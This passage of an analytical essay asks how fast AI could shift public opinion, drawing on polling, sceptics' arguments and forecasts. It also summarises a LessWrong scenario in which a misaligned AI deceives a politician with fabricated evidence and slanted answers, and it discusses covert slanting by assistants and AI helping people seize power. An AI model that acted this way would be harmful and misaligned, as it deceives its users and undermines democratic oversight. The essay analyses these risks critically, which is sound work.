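Working through party leaders has a different limit, which is how far their supporters will follow them. Danish voters moved by about 15 points when their own party reversed its position on welfare, while other parties' voters did not move. Simon and Altay cite research showing that people stop following their party when it goes too strongly against their interests or too far from their views. A party leader under an AI's influence could probably persuade supporters to accept a cut in unemployment benefit, but it should be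 much harder to persuade them to accept an end to elections.

### Attention and long personal contact

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, makes the main sceptical case about attention in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*. He accepts that chatbots change minds in experiments but thinks they are unlikely to shift election results much in the near future. Messages normally have to compete for people's attention, whereas the experiments paid people to talk to the AI. Deeply held political views are also hard to change, and people find reasons to discount sources they dislike. Simon compares the fear of AI with the earlier fear of *microtargeting*, in which campaigns use personal data to tailor messages to individuals. The firm Cambridge Analytica became notorious for supposedly using it to sway the 2016 American presidential election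 and British EU referendum, but later research largely debunked the claims made for the technique.

Simon and Altay add that producing more propaganda does little if people don't want more of it. The internet already has plenty of falsehoods that hardly anyone reads, and those who do read them were often looking for something that supports their views. Simon and Altay also point out that the large effects of AI many predicted for the 2024 elections did not appear.

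That is good evidence about fake images and mass-produced text, which were the main worry in 2024, but much weaker evidence about conversations with an AI that someone uses every day. Simon and Altay list close relationships between people and AI among the possible risks, and they expect people to trust AI more as it becomes more accurate. Their forecast is also limited to elections in democracies.

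Barnes starts from much the same evidence as the sceptics. Short messages from strangers change few minds, and Barnes suggests an evolutionary reason. People have always lived among others who tried to manipulate them, so natural selection should have left few easy ways to do it. Barnes also notes that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. (In Pew's panel of registered voters, the figure was 9% in under two years.)

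But friends and partners probably influence people far more than campaigns do, because they have far more time with them. No campaign could ever afford to give each voter a persuasive friend. Barnes describes two kinds of AI that might take that role:

- A *companion* would form an emotional bond with about half of the people who had free use of it, within some months. It would then affect their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner does, and whoever controlled it would choose the opinions.
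- An *assistant* would be right so often about things people can check that they came to rely on it for things they can't. They might let it summarise the news for them, for example.

Barnes put the chance of each at 30%, counting only cases in which the technology became possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. Barnes called these "very made-up numbers".

The comparison with a partner is also uncertain. Barnes concedes that data on how far partners change each other's views are hard to find, and couples often agree because people choose partners who think as they do. Suppose an AI companion moved its user by 20 points on some issue, about as much as learning of a gay friend or relative did in Lee and Mutz's panel. National opinion would then move by six points if 30% of adults had an AI companion, and by one point if 5% did.

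#### How far companions and assistants have spread

Barnes sketched several scenarios for five years ahead, which is about now. In the pessimistic scenario, nearly all teenagers have tried an AI companion and 30% of young single people use one regularly. In the optimistic one, perhaps 5% of the population use romantic chatbots and are embarrassed about it.

So far, American adults are closer to the optimistic version. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 5% had used AI for companionship, and The Next Web reports that Pew found 4% had used it for companionship and 10% for emotional support. These polls leave out teenagers, and some adults may not want to admit to having an AI companion.

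Assistants have spread much further. In the Quinnipiac polls, the share of adults who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, and 15% had asked it for personal advice. AP-NORC (2026) asked where people get information about the government and found that the share using chatbots daily had risen from 6% to 11% in two years.

Most people don't ask these assistants what to think. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an analysis by the political scientist Jonathan Nagler of two collections of chatbot queries. Between 5% and 18% of the queries were political, and far more of them asked for facts, such as the date of an election, than for a judgment, such as whom to vote for. Some chatbots have nonetheless recommended candidates, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*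 (McQue, 2026). An assistant could also influence people without stating an opinion, by choosing which facts to include.

Barnes expected AI companions and assistants to take several years to spread. That spread may be well under way before anyone uses them for persuasion, because companies are already distributing assistants for ordinary commercial reasons. The delay therefore doesn't necessarily mean that persuasion would be slow once it began. The polling record can't show how fast opinion would move then, because no past persuader had the kind of audience these assistants would provide.

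Political campaigns are further behind. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that some experimented with AI text conversations before the midterm elections, mostly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. These conversations are still contact with a stranger, where the sceptics' case is strongest.

### Whether people trust AI

Distrust should slow persuasion, so changes in public trust in AI matter. The trend depends on what pollsters ask about. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) includes a question about whether information from AI is reliable, while Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers trust in the businesses that use it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the latest results on whether people think AI will do good or harm.

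| What American adults said | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Not confident that information from AI is reliable (AP-NORC) | 61% in 2023, 64% in 2024 | 49% in 2026 |
| Can trust AI's information most or almost all of the time (Quinnipiac) | 22% in April 2025 | 21% in March 2026 |
| Trust businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | 27% in 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
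| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025 | 53% in September 2026 |
| AI will do more to hurt than help society (AP-NORC) | 44% in 2025 | 52% in 2026 |

In the past year or so, Americans have become more hostile to AI as a force in society, but the first two rows show no fall in trust in its answers, and AP-NORC's figures show a clear improvement over two years. People can hold both attitudes because someone can find a chatbot's answers useful and still expect the technology to put people out of work.

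*AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) does find that trust is declining as use rises, and that AI is the tenth most distrusted of 198 business categories tracked by the research firm Morning Consult. But poll questions about an industry or brand may also pick up feelings about its owners, not only its products. In September, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Trust in AI's answers probably matters more for persuasion.

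Trust in AI's answers is still low. YouGov (2026) found in February that 58% of Americans trusted AI not much or not at all. Chatbots ranked last among the 15 sources of information on the government in an AP-NORC poll, with 7% of respondents trusting them a great deal or quite a bit.

Low trust doesn't necessarily mean little influence, though. In the same poll, 42% of people got information about the government from social media every day, but only 12% had much trust in it. People don't trust human persuaders much either. When AP-NORC asked how often various things are based on facts, 16% said "always" or "often" for the results of AI chat programs, 18% for news reporting, and 12% for the campaign messages of either party. If people act on these opinions, distrust should hold AI back no more than it holds back the politicians it would compete with.

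#### Whether societies notice and resist

Another sceptical view is that a society, unlike a computer, adapts when an attacker repeats the same trick. People talk to each other, become suspicious and organise against whoever is trying to manipulate them, so a method that worked on the first million people might fail on the next ten million.

Americans already seem ready to resist AI persuasion, and would probably react strongly to proof that a popular assistant had been slanting its answers. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% hold that view. According to Quinnipiac, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

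That proof is hard to get. People notice a public campaign, and fact-checkers can examine a single viral fake, but small omissions spread over millions of private conversations give them no such item to examine. Researchers could detect a slant by asking an assistant the same questions many times, but only if they knew what to look for and the assistant treated them like everyone else. Resistance is therefore a good reason to doubt that an open AI campaign could change opinion much faster than in the past, but a weaker reason to doubt that hidden influence could.

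### Persuading a few people instead of millions

The easiest premise to dispute is that taking power requires moving mass opinion. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how an AI with goals its makers didn't intend might try to influence a single politician.

In the essay's example, the AI tries to convince the politician that a longtime adviser is secretly working against them. It says so directly, in its usual helpful tone. The chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is often away. A think tank report, written with AI, criticises the adviser's record, and emails arrive from real and fake constituents. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest it can find. All this takes about a month. The politician once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure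 bill and suffered badly for it, so they have good reason to listen this time.

People know they should resist a sales pitch, but here the persuader is the politician's most capable adviser, and politicians have usually benefited from believing it. Those who stopped to check every claim would lose time to rivals who didn't.

The essay answers three objections:

- **Governments adopt technology slowly.** In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network.
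- **People are stubborn.** The AI rarely has to challenge anyone's identity or deepest beliefs, and it can present a claim in whatever way suits the listener.
- **The truth will come out.** The AI filters much of what the politician reads, and people often keep false beliefs even when others correct them. A rival AI might expose the lie, but it would need both a reason to do so and access to the politician.

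The essay makes strong assumptions. It supposes that AIs do every kind of remote work better than people, deliberately promote falsehoods and may cooperate with each other, and that nobody has taken precautions. It suggests some precautions, such as having AIs with conflicting goals check one another and not giving all the copies of an AI in a government a shared memory. It claims only that most people could be led to do something slightly outside what now seems reasonable, not that an AI could make them believe anything.

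The essay doesn't address the objection that a politician can dismiss an adviser alone but would need help to hand over a country. Other officials, judges, soldiers and many ordinary staff would have to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or raise the alarm. Persuading a few people is therefore most dangerous where a few people already hold great power, as in a dictatorship, a military command or perhaps a leading AI company. In a democracy with working courts and a free press, an AI would have to persuade many more people, though possibly still far fewer than a majority of the public.

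An AI could also pick out ambitious people and help them gain power. This doesn't require persuading most of the public, since revolutionaries have taken power with only a minority behind them. But many spent years failing before they had a chance to succeed because of a war or economic collapse.

Opinion polls don't help estimate how long it takes to win over one official. Histories of fraud, espionage and coups would be a better guide, since they include many cases in which people misled someone powerful who trusted them.

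Even where mass opinion matters, a small shift can be enough. Moving one voter in a hundred from one candidate to the other would reverse a result of 50.5% to 49.5%, and the effect would have to last only until polling day. So persuasion might not need years to matter, even if opinion never moves faster than it has in the past. Sceptics reply that campaigns already spend enormous sums trying to win over that one voter in a hundred, usually without much success. Winning one election also gives a government limited powers for a limited time, unless it goes on to remove the limits.

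### Where past rates are informative

How useful the polling record is depends on what the AI, or whoever controls it, is trying to do.

| Scenario | How useful past yearly rates are | A better guide where they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Open campaigning on a familiar issue, with opponents free to reply | Very useful, with about three points a year as a ceiling for lasting change | None needed |
| Swinging a close election | Of limited use, because a small, brief shift can be enough | Field experiments on campaigns |
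| Shaping opinion on a new subject | Of limited use, because few people have settled views | Concern about AI, up 14 points in eight months |
| Controlling the news and silencing opponents | Of little use | Russian opinion of foreign countries |
| Slanting an assistant that people already rely on | Of little use, because nothing like it existed | Long experiments with repeated conversations |
| Exploiting a crisis | Of no use for the speed of change | Event-driven cases, at five to ten points a month |
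| Persuading a few officials | Of no use | Fraud, espionage and coups |

The first row covers most of what political campaigns and advocacy groups are likely to do with AI. A forecast that they will suddenly convert the public would need very strong evidence, because it would contradict nearly everything in the polling record. The cases where past rates don't apply mostly depend on something else being in place first, such as control of the media, a widely trusted product, a crisis or access to people in power. These conditions could take years to develop or might already exist, and that would determine the speed of the whole attempt more than how fast people change their minds.
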